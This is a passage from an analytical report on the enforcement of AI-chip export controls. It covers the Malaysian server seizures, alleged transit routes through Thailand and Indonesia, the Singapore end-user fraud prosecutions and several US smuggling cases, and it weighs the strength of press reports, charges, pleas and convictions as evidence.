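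The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said that the papers falsely described the servers as electronic components and that the shipment was bound for another country without the permit that Malaysia requires for such re-exports. Customs believes that a syndicate is using Malaysia as a transit point to avoid restrictions on the way to the next destination. Aspalila linked the syndicate to at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than 100 million ringgit (*AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). Customs had called in a Malaysian firm that facilitated the shipment to assist the investigation.

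Customs described the servers' route only as running from one Asian country to another. Aspalila declined to give details of the chips' origin or final destination. Both news agencies mention China as the reason Washington pressed Malaysia to introduce permits, but neither quotes an official who names it as the destination. The public evidence therefore supports a false declaration and an attempted re-export without a permit, but it does not establish that the shipment was going to China. The servers never left the airport, so they did not reach any end user.

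In one of the linked cases, officers at the same airport found 72 servers on 5 June, declared as "computer components" and also bound for an unnamed Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) places them in the airport's Free Commercial Zone, again without permits. Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, or about 735,000 ringgit each, less than half the roughly 1.65 million per server in October. The June machines were probably older or held fewer accelerators, so a combined count of "102 AI servers" would be a poor measure of the computing power involved.

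The two seizures come to 102.4 million ringgit. If the syndicate's total of "more than 100 million" is close to the true figure, the other three cases were small. Seizures include only what officers opened by chance or on suspicion, so they don't indicate how many similar crates went through unopened.

No charges over either seizure appear to have become public by early December 2026, but the government has widened its inquiries. On 13 November the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left and, if so, whether they had left lawfully. On 19 November Deputy Minister Sim Tze Tzin told Parliament about a review, under Malaysian law, of chips brought into the country or routed through it (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). With no import licences to count, the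 reviewers will presumably have to reconstruct arrivals from customs declarations and data centre records. A search of the declarations for servers would miss shipments declared as "computer components", as the two at the airport were.

### Routes through Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand is part of a much larger alleged route. In the indictment that mentions repacking, American prosecutors allege that servers went through Taiwan to a Southeast Asian buyer, identified only as Company-1, and then to China. By May 2026 all three defendants had pleaded not guilty. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several end customers. Bloomberg attributes both identifications to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Alibaba denied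 involvement and any business relationship with OBON, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment. US authorities had not publicly accused either company, and Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report.

Bloomberg also used import records compiled by the platform Big Trade Data, which anyone can check. According to the indictment, the server maker paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply at about that time, recovered in 2025 and climbed sharply in April and May. The match supports the claim that OBON is Company-1. It doesn't show that the servers went on to China, because the records cover only goods entering Thailand. The spring surge could also have an innocent explanation, since the United States was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand and a legitimate buyer would have hurried too.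 Public claims that the servers went from Thailand to China rest on the prosecutors' allegations and Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

Another route through Thailand may never have carried a server. In March 2026 the FBI arrested Stanley Yi Zheng, and Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English surrendered three days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that they sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company for illegal shipment to China through Thailand. The chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the first order fell through, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. In April 2024 English allegedly tried to order 500 servers through a different Thai company, again certifying the end user, but that sale also fell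 through. An estimate of the flow through Thailand based on purchase orders or end-user statements would have included these 500 servers, which never shipped.

Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, cites a senior Indonesian official who spoke anonymously. The official said that police searched the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, earlier in 2026 after a request from the FBI. They found no GPUs, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked. The official also alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed companies was likely shipped to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet.

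A rack is the frame that holds servers, so unused racks suggest that nobody installed accelerators at that site. They do not show whether any accelerators reached Indonesia or where they went next. The private jet claim is hard to assess without knowing the aircraft or the quantity. A large business jet can carry roughly three tonnes, or about 14 packaged servers of the DGX B300's weight, so moving a thousand servers would take some 70 flights. That many flights should have left airport and customs records, but none have become public.

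A company's registered address is not much help either. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary is registered in a South Jakarta office building but is not on the tenant list, and the receptionist directed Soeriaatmadja's newspaper to another company's office on the same floor. An employee there confirmed that Megaspeed uses the office and said that it also rents space on an industrial estate outside the city. In Bangkok, OBON was also missing from the lobby directory at its official address, although building staff confirmed that its employees worked there. Both cases warrant questions, but a company with only a small shared office can still run thousands of servers if it rents space in a data centre.

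A senior Indonesian police officer declined to comment on how many GPUs might have passed through the country. On 17 November the national police spokesman, Johnny Eddizon, said the force would look into the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips through Indonesia to China, according to Jawa Pos' *Polri Dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Cip Nvidia dari Indonesia ke Tiongkok* (2026). The police have not published a finding.

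New shipments face obstacles well before they reach a transit hub. A week after the American licence requirements for the region took effect, TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new controls. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that Nvidia told server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments immediately. The 100 servers from Taoyuan would now need an American licence, and even with one they might not leave the factory while the halt lasts.

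## Judging a false end-user statement: the Singapore server cases

In the hypothetical order from Taoyuan, every document was accurate when written, yet 40 servers still went to China. Conversely, a buyer can lie to its supplier about who will use the servers and then send them somewhere that needs no licence. Between February 2025 and November 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged five people and six companies in a case about what buyers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus. None of the charges police have announced is for sending equipment to China, although many news reports describe the case that way.

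### Six questions

Six questions help to separate what a case like this has established from what people assume about it. Three concern misrepresentation:

1. Did somebody make a statement about who would hold or use the equipment?
2. Was it false?
3. Did the speaker know that?

The other three concern diversion:

4. Did the equipment contain controlled chips?
5. Where did it go?
6. Did that delivery need a licence that nobody had obtained?

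To find out whether a buyer lied, an investigator needs the buyer's messages to the supplier and evidence of what the buyer was planning when it sent them. Establishing whether anyone diverted the servers requires serial numbers, shipping records and the licensing rules in force on the day of delivery.

Suppose the Singapore reseller had told the server maker in Taoyuan that it would run all 100 servers itself, although it had already sold them to the operator in Johor. The statement is false, the reseller knows it, and the servers contain controlled chips. But nobody has diverted the servers, because they are in Johor with a company that has no Chinese parent, and in March 2026 such a sale needed no American licence.

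A false statement about the end user is evidence of diversion, because people who plan to break export rules have an obvious reason to lie. But resellers also have reason to lie if their contracts allow sales only to end users, or if they fear that a supplier short of stock will serve real users first. How much a lie should raise suspicion of diversion depends on how common those other motives are.

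### Press reports, charges, pleas and convictions

The evidence for an answer can be a press report, a charge, a guilty plea or a conviction, from weakest to strongest. A press report is only as reliable as its source, so a report based on a charge sheet is no stronger than the charge.

When prosecutors bring a charge, they commit to names, dates and a specific offence, usually after seeing evidence that the public has not. The charge is still one side's account, and they can amend or withdraw it.

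A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the accused admits the offence against their own interest. But pleas often follow negotiation, and the accused admits only the facts that the prosecution puts to the court. Someone could plead guilty to misleading Dell without admitting anything about where the servers went.

A conviction after a trial is the best support for calling an end-user statement false, because the defence could challenge the evidence and the judge found every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. An appeal court may still overturn the conviction.

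Ministers' statements fall between press reports and charges in reliability. A named minister, unlike an anonymous source, has to answer for a mistake, but no court will test the statement.

Readers should assess the evidence that someone lied to a supplier separately from the evidence of where the servers went. Even if a court convicts someone of the lie, the only evidence that the servers went to China may be an anonymous quotation in a newspaper.

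### The raids and the first charges

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations in Singapore, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies. The next day prosecutors charged three of those arrested. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie worked for Aperia, a Singapore technology group, while Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

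Singapore Customs was also checking for offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, which deal most directly with the movement of goods. Police have since announced charges under five other laws, but none under these two.

The original charges did not name the suppliers. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reports that on 6 March 2025 prosecutors amended the first charge against Wei and Woon to name Dell and added a second about Supermicro. They accused Li of falsely telling Supermicro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of unidentified items. They also charged him under the Computer Misuse Act over access to a bank account, a charge that has no direct bearing on where any server went.

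Lok and Kok report in *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* that the charge sheets against Wei and Woon concerned an assurance that the items would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee" or end users. That assurance would be false if the servers were already destined for another company in the same street.

A week later, on 13 March, prosecutors told the court that the alleged offences amounted to more than US$390 million (about S$519 million), according to a law firm's note, Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). Some US$250 million of this related to Wei and Woon, which leaves about US$140 million, presumably for Li. The total seems to be the price of the servers. It is not an estimate of the suppliers' losses or of the value of chips that reached China.

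By early May all three men were out on bail, set at S$1 million for Li and S$800,000 each for Wei and Woon, according to *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (Alkhatib, 2025).

### The charges of April and July 2026

Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, on 2 April 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), she allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon between November 2023 and February 2025, the month of the raids, to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of servers "when this was not the case".

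In July, the Singapore Police Force added Asus to the list of suppliers and announced the first charges against companies (*Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Three of the four companies belong to the Aperia group: Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and A-Speed Infotech. Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told the suppliers that one of these three would be the end user.

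The fourth company is Luxuriate Your Life. Police allege that in November 2023 Li twice misled Supermicro by saying that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was its employee. In the 2025 account, the company was instead to be the end user. Under the later version, Li had told Supermicro that other companies would use the servers, so evidence of a tenant, even a Chinese one, would not by itself make the statement false, but evidence that Luxuriate Your Life never held the servers would. The alleged lie about his job could be proved without any information about the servers.

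Police also announced money-laundering charges against the three Aperia officers. Wei is accused of putting the largest sum, about S$38 million in alleged criminal benefits, towards a house valued at S$55 million. Police have prohibited the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts.

| Accused | Role, according to police | Charges announced by 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
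| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 1 fraudulent trading, 1 computer misuse, 1 concerning a director's duties |
| Aperia International | Alleged buyer | 5 fraud |
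| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Alleged buyer | 2 fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Alleged buyer | 1 fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Alleged buyer | 2 fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of the two companies below | 41 money laundering |
| Superphi | Alleged buyer from Aperia | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Alleged buyer from Aperia | 35 money laundering |

The table lists 36 fraud charges, but many of them probably concern the same events. The three Aperia officers face eight each and their companies face eight between them, probably over the same eight sets of communications. With Li's two, that makes about ten alleged frauds.

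The accused had not entered pleas by 1 July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). Accounts of what Wei did on 6 July differ. Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, reports that he formally pleaded not guilty. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that his lawyers said he and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge. Both accounts point to a trial.

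In an early indication of the defence, Wei's lawyers also said that the charges concern commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, which had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. Changing export rules could explain why a buyer misunderstood which sales needed a licence, but they are a weaker explanation for telling a supplier that the servers were for one company if they were meant for another.

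The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies on 14 August. At these conferences the parties deal with disclosure and timetables, and the court does not decide guilt. The cases against all four people were still pending in mid-November.

### The 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national who had been a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), police allege that the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. For each transaction, prosecutors brought one charge against a company and one against Shi for consenting to it.

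These are money-laundering charges under a Singapore law on the benefits of crime. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were proceeds of Aperia International's fraud on its suppliers. They have not accused Shi of making any statement to Dell, Supermicro or Asus. The case against Shi and his companies therefore depends on whether Aperia International defrauded its suppliers.

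Early reports were unreliable on the details. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) dates the charges to 12 November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) correctly describes the charges as money-laundering offences in its first sentence, but says in its second that Shi was charged with consenting to fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) identifies the offence correctly in its summary.

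The new charges matter to the older ones because they include an allegation that Aperia International resold servers it had bought. A company stops being a server's end user when it resells it. If prosecutors can match the 917 servers to orders in which Aperia International promised to be the end user, they will have good evidence that the promises were false, especially if the company had agreed to the resale before making them.

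The transactions do not show where the servers were. All three companies are incorporated in Singapore, but the servers may have been in another country when they changed hands. The charges also do not cover what Superphi and NJ Global Financial did with the servers afterwards.

Even the amount of computing power is uncertain. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) puts the purchases at more than US$100 million. At exactly US$100 million, the 917 servers would have averaged about US$109,000 each, roughly a quarter of the US$400,000 assumed earlier for a current server with eight accelerators. Either the total was well above US$100 million, or many of the servers held fewer or cheaper accelerators, or none. The evidence therefore doesn't support a claim that 7,336 accelerators, eight for each server, went missing.

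Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. On each money-laundering charge, an individual faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. A company faces a maximum fine of S$1 million or twice the value of the alleged benefits, whichever is greater.

### What section 424B requires

The fraud charges fall under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers false representations connected with contracts for goods or services. Parliament added it in a reform that took effect in 2020. The section resembles the English offence of fraud by false representation.

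Prosecutors have to prove that the accused made an untrue or misleading representation, knew that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and had a fraudulent or dishonest purpose. An honest mistake on a form is therefore not enough. Where prosecutors allege a conspiracy, as they do against Wei, Woon and Lim, they also have to connect each person to the plan. They attribute the three's statements to the companies because the three allegedly made them as key officers.

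Timing will probably matter, because an end-user statement is usually a promise about the future. Suppose a company tells Dell in January that it will use 50 servers itself, loses its main client in March and sells the servers in April. The January statement was sincere, and the sale is at most a breach of contract unless the company repeated the statement when it no longer meant it. To prove fraud, prosecutors need evidence of what the company intended in January, such as a resale contract it had already signed. A pattern of quick resales over fifteen months would also make it harder to believe the company was sincere.

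The meaning of "end user" may also be in dispute. A cloud company that keeps its servers and rents out time on them could honestly call itself the end user, even though its clients run the programs, but a company buying servers for immediate resale could not.

Fraud under section 424B does not require the supplier to lose money. The section focuses on what the accused said and intended, whereas the older offence of cheating requires prosecutors to show that the accused deceived somebody and that the deception had an effect. The police's statements about the suppliers do not allege that Dell, Supermicro or Asus went unpaid.

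The alleged benefits also look more like a reseller's profit than the value of stolen goods. For the three Aperia officers, they total about S$43 million (US$33 million). That is 13 per cent of the US$250 million that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon in March 2025, although the two sums may not cover the same sales. The defence could argue that a buyer who paid the full price made no wrongful gain. The prosecution would probably answer that the buyer gained servers the supplier would have refused to sell had it known the truth.

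The final destination is not an element of the offence either. Aperia International could be guilty if it falsely told Dell that it would be the end user while meaning to sell the servers to a Singapore hospital. A court could therefore convict all the accused under section 424B without finding that any server left Singapore. Evidence about the destination could still help explain why somebody lied, and a judge might consider it in sentencing.

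For each charge, an individual faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both, while a company faces a fine. Parliament set the maximum sentence for all the frauds that this section of the law covers, most of which have nothing to do with chips, so it doesn't imply anything about China.

### Malaysia, and possibly beyond

The main public evidence about the route comes from K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law. He said on 3 March 2025 that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. It was unclear whether Malaysia was the final destination, and Singapore had asked the Malaysian and American authorities for information. A year later, Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) still described the final destination as unclear.

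According to Chua, Shanmugam also said that the servers likely contained items under American export control. Lok and Kok wrote three days later that officials had stopped short of saying so. The accounts may differ because the reporters read the word "likely" differently. Neither report gives a chip model, which a reader would need to check his statement against the control list.

With the minister's statements included, the evidence on the six questions looks like this in early December 2026.

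| Question | Aperia | Luxuriate Your Life | Superphi and NJ Global Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a statement? | Charge, contested | Charge | No allegation |
| Was it false? | Charge, contested | Charge | No allegation |
| Did the speaker know? | Charge, contested | Charge | No allegation about a statement; charge that they had grounds to suspect the servers' origin |
| Controlled chips? | "Likely", according to the minister | "Likely", according to the minister | No separate official finding |
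| Where did the servers go? | Malaysia, according to the minister; 917 allegedly sold to two Singapore companies | Malaysia, according to the minister | No public allegation |
| Was a required licence missing? | No allegation | No allegation | No allegation |

The minister spoke about the servers in the case as a whole, so his answers may not hold for every purchase by every company. He also spoke twenty months before the charges over the 917 servers, and nobody has said publicly whether those are the ones that went to Malaysia.

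The last row would be empty even with proof that every server reached Malaysia, because the United States did not then require a licence to supply an ordinary buyer there.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore's courts try offences under Singapore law, and breaking the American export rules on accelerators is not one of them. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told Parliament in February 2025 that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it would enforce those agreed multilaterally. The Ministry of Home Affairs repeated that position on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement about a separate company in the same wider investigation. It added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round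 foreign controls through fraud or dishonesty.

Shanmugam said that a false representation made in Singapore about the servers' final destination, such as one made to a supplier's Singapore branch, would break the country's own laws.

The choice also suits the available evidence. Police in Singapore can seize a company's computers, question its staff and ask its banks for statements. By 6 March 2025 they had taken 42 phones and computers for forensic examination. To prove that servers left Malaysia, they would need records and witnesses in at least one other country. The minister said that no country could deal with an international chain of events alone.

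There is a good case for policing the trade this way. The authorities can bring charges without first finding a server in Shenzhen. A buyer who cannot safely lie to a supplier has to find one that does not ask, or tell the truth and risk a refusal. The threat of prison and the loss of a S$55 million house should make other resellers more careful, and the charges against companies give their directors a reason to check what the sales staff write.

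But fraud law leaves large gaps. A reseller doesn't defraud its supplier if the supplier never asks about the end user, and some suppliers never ask. An honest first buyer commits no fraud either, even if the company that buys its old servers two years later sends them to China. A fraud prosecution can also punish lies about lawful deliveries, which may encourage honest dealing in Singapore but does little to serve the purpose of the American controls. Fraud charges probably deter diversion best among resellers who need new equipment from large manufacturers, since those manufacturers are the most likely to demand an end-user statement.

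### From fraud charges to smuggling headlines

The objection to this approach is more about how people read it than about the law. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek* appeared after the first arrests, when the charges were for defrauding suppliers, but its headline refers to a smuggling ring, a destination and a customer. In November 2026, when the charges were for money laundering, the headline of the site's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* described the 917 servers as "smuggled". The headline on Hess's report of Wei's plea describes the case as one of alleged smuggling to China.

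Police have been far more restrained. In their releases of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, they wrote about servers, suppliers and false representations, and did not mention Nvidia, China or Malaysia. Careful reporters have also distinguished the fraud charges from the alleged smuggling. Lim (2025), in *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*, used "reportedly" to describe the link. The Edge Singapore wrote that the technology was "potentially" finding its way to China, and that prosecutors had not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing.

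The link to DeepSeek comes largely from timing. The raids came a month after DeepSeek released R1, and Tan writes that the Singapore case came to light after the American investigation into DeepSeek's chips. Singapore's government says that its inquiry began with an anonymous tip and that no other country had requested it. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, though Nvidia has an interest in the answer.

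It is still reasonable to suspect that the servers went to China, because somebody allegedly hid the real users of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers at a time when Chinese buyers had difficulty obtaining such equipment legally. A reporter can accurately write that prosecutors have charged people with lying about servers that may have gone to China, but it would be wrong to treat the US$390 million or the 917 servers as a measured amount of smuggling.

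The trials could improve the evidence. To show that Aperia was not the end user, prosecutors may call its customers or produce delivery records, and the defence could then challenge that evidence in court. If the accused plead guilty after all, the agreed facts could cover only the e-mails to Dell, Supermicro and Asus.

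## Proving diversion to China: the United States prosecutions

The American cases since August 2025 contain the best public evidence of diversion to China. Prosecutors in these cases have to address where the goods went or were meant to go, because they charge people with sending controlled goods to China without a licence, or with agreeing or trying to do so. Singapore's prosecutors can win their fraud cases without showing where the servers went. The strength of the American evidence varies a great deal. In one case a man and his company have admitted illegal exports, while in another no server ever shipped.

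### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. The statement does not name them. The six cases in the table are probably the same investigations, though matching totals do not prove it. The table also has 17 defendants if Hao Global, a Texas company, is counted alongside the 16 people. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports 14 defendants in five cases, which matches the table without the three people charged in Georgia.

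| Case, month announced, defendants | Goods and value | Alleged route to China | Alleged false statements | Evidence about China | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025: Geng, Yang | GPUs including H100s, tens of millions of dollars | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Label misdescribed controlled GPUs | Payments from China and Hong Kong; messages on phones | No pleas at first hearing, August 2025 |
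| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025: Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | False destinations, fake contracts | $3.89 million wired from China | One guilty plea, reported December 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025: Hsu, Hao Global, Yuan, Gong | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million including attempts | Direct or through unnamed countries | Goods and recipients misdescribed | Guilty pleas; over $50 million wired from China | Hsu and Hao Global guilty, October 2025; Yuan and Gong in custody, December 2025 |
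| Supermicro, New York, March 2026: Liaw, Chang, Sun | Servers: $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan, then a Southeast Asian company | That company presented as end user | Messages about delivery places in China; a guilty plea | Sun guilty, October 2026; Liaw contests the charges; Chang at large |
| Thai orders, Georgia, March 2026: Zheng, Kelly, English | 750 servers for $170 million, later 500 more; none shipped | Thailand | Certificates about destination and end user | Messages about Chinese customers | Charged by complaint, March 2026 |
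| EarthMade, California, October 2026: Lui | Servers, more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Documents naming permissible end users | An alleged accomplice's statement to a Malaysian official | Indicted September 2026, then arrested |

Some of the older entries may be out of date. EconoTimes reports that the records of its five cases include judgments and a decision excluding key evidence, but does not say in which cases.

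On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, in the Supermicro case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). He would be the eighteenth defendant. The superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, charges Shao, Liaw and Chang, but not Sun, who has already pleaded guilty.

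The values in the table cannot be added up because they measure different things. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a total of roughly $974 million in "diverted chips and servers" for four of the cases. This adds $510 million in servers allegedly diverted, $300 million in servers allegedly smuggled, $160 million in chips, including attempted exports, and $3.89 million in payments. The $510 million also covers only a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted about two years. The total is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what reached China.

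### Knowledge, wilfulness and crimes without a delivery

The main charge in most of these cases comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. Under the act, anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules, or wilfully attempts or conspires to break them, faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges of money laundering and smuggling, which here means sending goods out of the United States illegally.

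The two mental elements that matter are knowledge and wilfulness. Under the EAR, knowledge concerns facts, such as where the goods are going. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which a court can infer when someone consciously disregards what they have seen or deliberately avoids finding out. Wilfulness depends on what the person knew about the law. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that people act wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they do not know which rule they are breaking. Courts have applied much the same test to export crimes.

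A reseller in Singapore might sell 40 servers to a company in Bangkok, which then sends them to China. If the reseller believes that the servers will stay in Bangkok, it does not know about the diversion. If somebody sends it a delivery address in Shenzhen and it asks no questions, a jury could infer that it knew. If it knows the servers are going to Shenzhen but believes that the Bangkok company has an American licence, it is probably not acting wilfully. BIS might still impose a civil penalty, which generally does not require proof of wilfulness.

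The Georgia case has unusually direct evidence on both points. In a group chat in July 2023, Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly discussed what the chips were worth in China, which bears on whether he knew where they would go. In March 2024 Matthew Kelly sent him a draft message to potential partners that mentioned Chinese customers and called China "a banned country for distribution". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Zheng told him to remove the references because they would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly replied that he had already told other people something similar, Zheng wrote, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". If the messages are genuine and complete, it will be hard to argue that the men thought the plan was legal.

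In October 2023 Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, and certified that they were not destined for China. He paid more than $20 million towards them in January 2024. The seller then noticed that Zheng's company was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was on the e-mails. Neither that order nor English's later one for 500 servers went through. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement.

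Prosecutors can charge the three men anyway because an agreement to commit a crime is punishable as a conspiracy whether or not the plan succeeds. An attempt also requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime, but not success. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), a drugs case, the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not automatically end when the police, unknown to the conspirators, have made its goal impossible. In the Florida case, Hon Ning Ho therefore faces four counts of violating ECRA, apparently one for each planned export, although law enforcement stopped two of the four.

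The rule has a good practical basis, because if only a completed delivery were a crime, agents would have to let the chips go, and much of the proof would then be in China. The law can punish people for schemes they were never competent to carry out, and the Georgia defendants did fail twice to get chips from the supplier, but a $20 million payment is much more than talk. Because the crime does not require delivery, a conspiracy conviction does not show that any chips arrived, so it cannot be used on its own to count them.

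### Operation Gatekeeper

The strongest proof of completed diversion comes from the Texas investigation, because the main defendants have admitted it. Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City near Houston, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, though the court documents remained sealed until December. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would get them. The chips ultimately went to China, Hong Kong and other destinations, and Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China.

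These pleas settle most of what the Singapore charges leave open. The two chip types are named, and both needed a licence for export to China throughout the period. Money came from China, and the man who arranged the exports admits that they were criminal. A US federal judge must also find a factual basis for a guilty plea before entering judgment on it, so there must be some evidence for the admission. The US government has since licensed some H200 sales to China, but those licences do not excuse earlier unlicensed exports by other sellers.

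Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets or resources, according to Dennis. Dennis also writes that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Such a company could not have financed chips worth $160 million itself, so its customers or other backers presumably did. The transfers from China cover a little under a third of that sum. The rest may have come through other countries, or some of the chips may never have been paid for.

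The case appears to have involved thousands of chips, but it is unclear how many reached mainland China. The $160 million includes attempts, though CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, describes it as the value of chips that the company sold to Chinese businesses. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 accelerators. The wider operation also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. If all of that had been Hsu's chips, about $110 million worth would remain, or some 3,700 accelerators, and an unknown share of those went to Hong Kong or the "other destinations".

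The admissions do not cover the other two defendants. Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen, headed the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen, owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each man separately conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. In Gong's case, prosecutors say that buyers claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence, and that workers in US warehouses relabelled them with the name of a nonexistent company. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled goods and, after the authorities detained a shipment, discussed what false account to give them. In December 2025, both men were in custody and the charges against them had not been proven.

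Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence.

The Texas case is only indirect evidence about the trade through Southeast Asia. It shows that Chinese buyers would pay for smuggled accelerators on this scale. Resellers in Singapore and Malaysia were handling the same products at the time, but the public account of Hsu's exports mentions neither country.

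### Supermicro and the 2,107 servers

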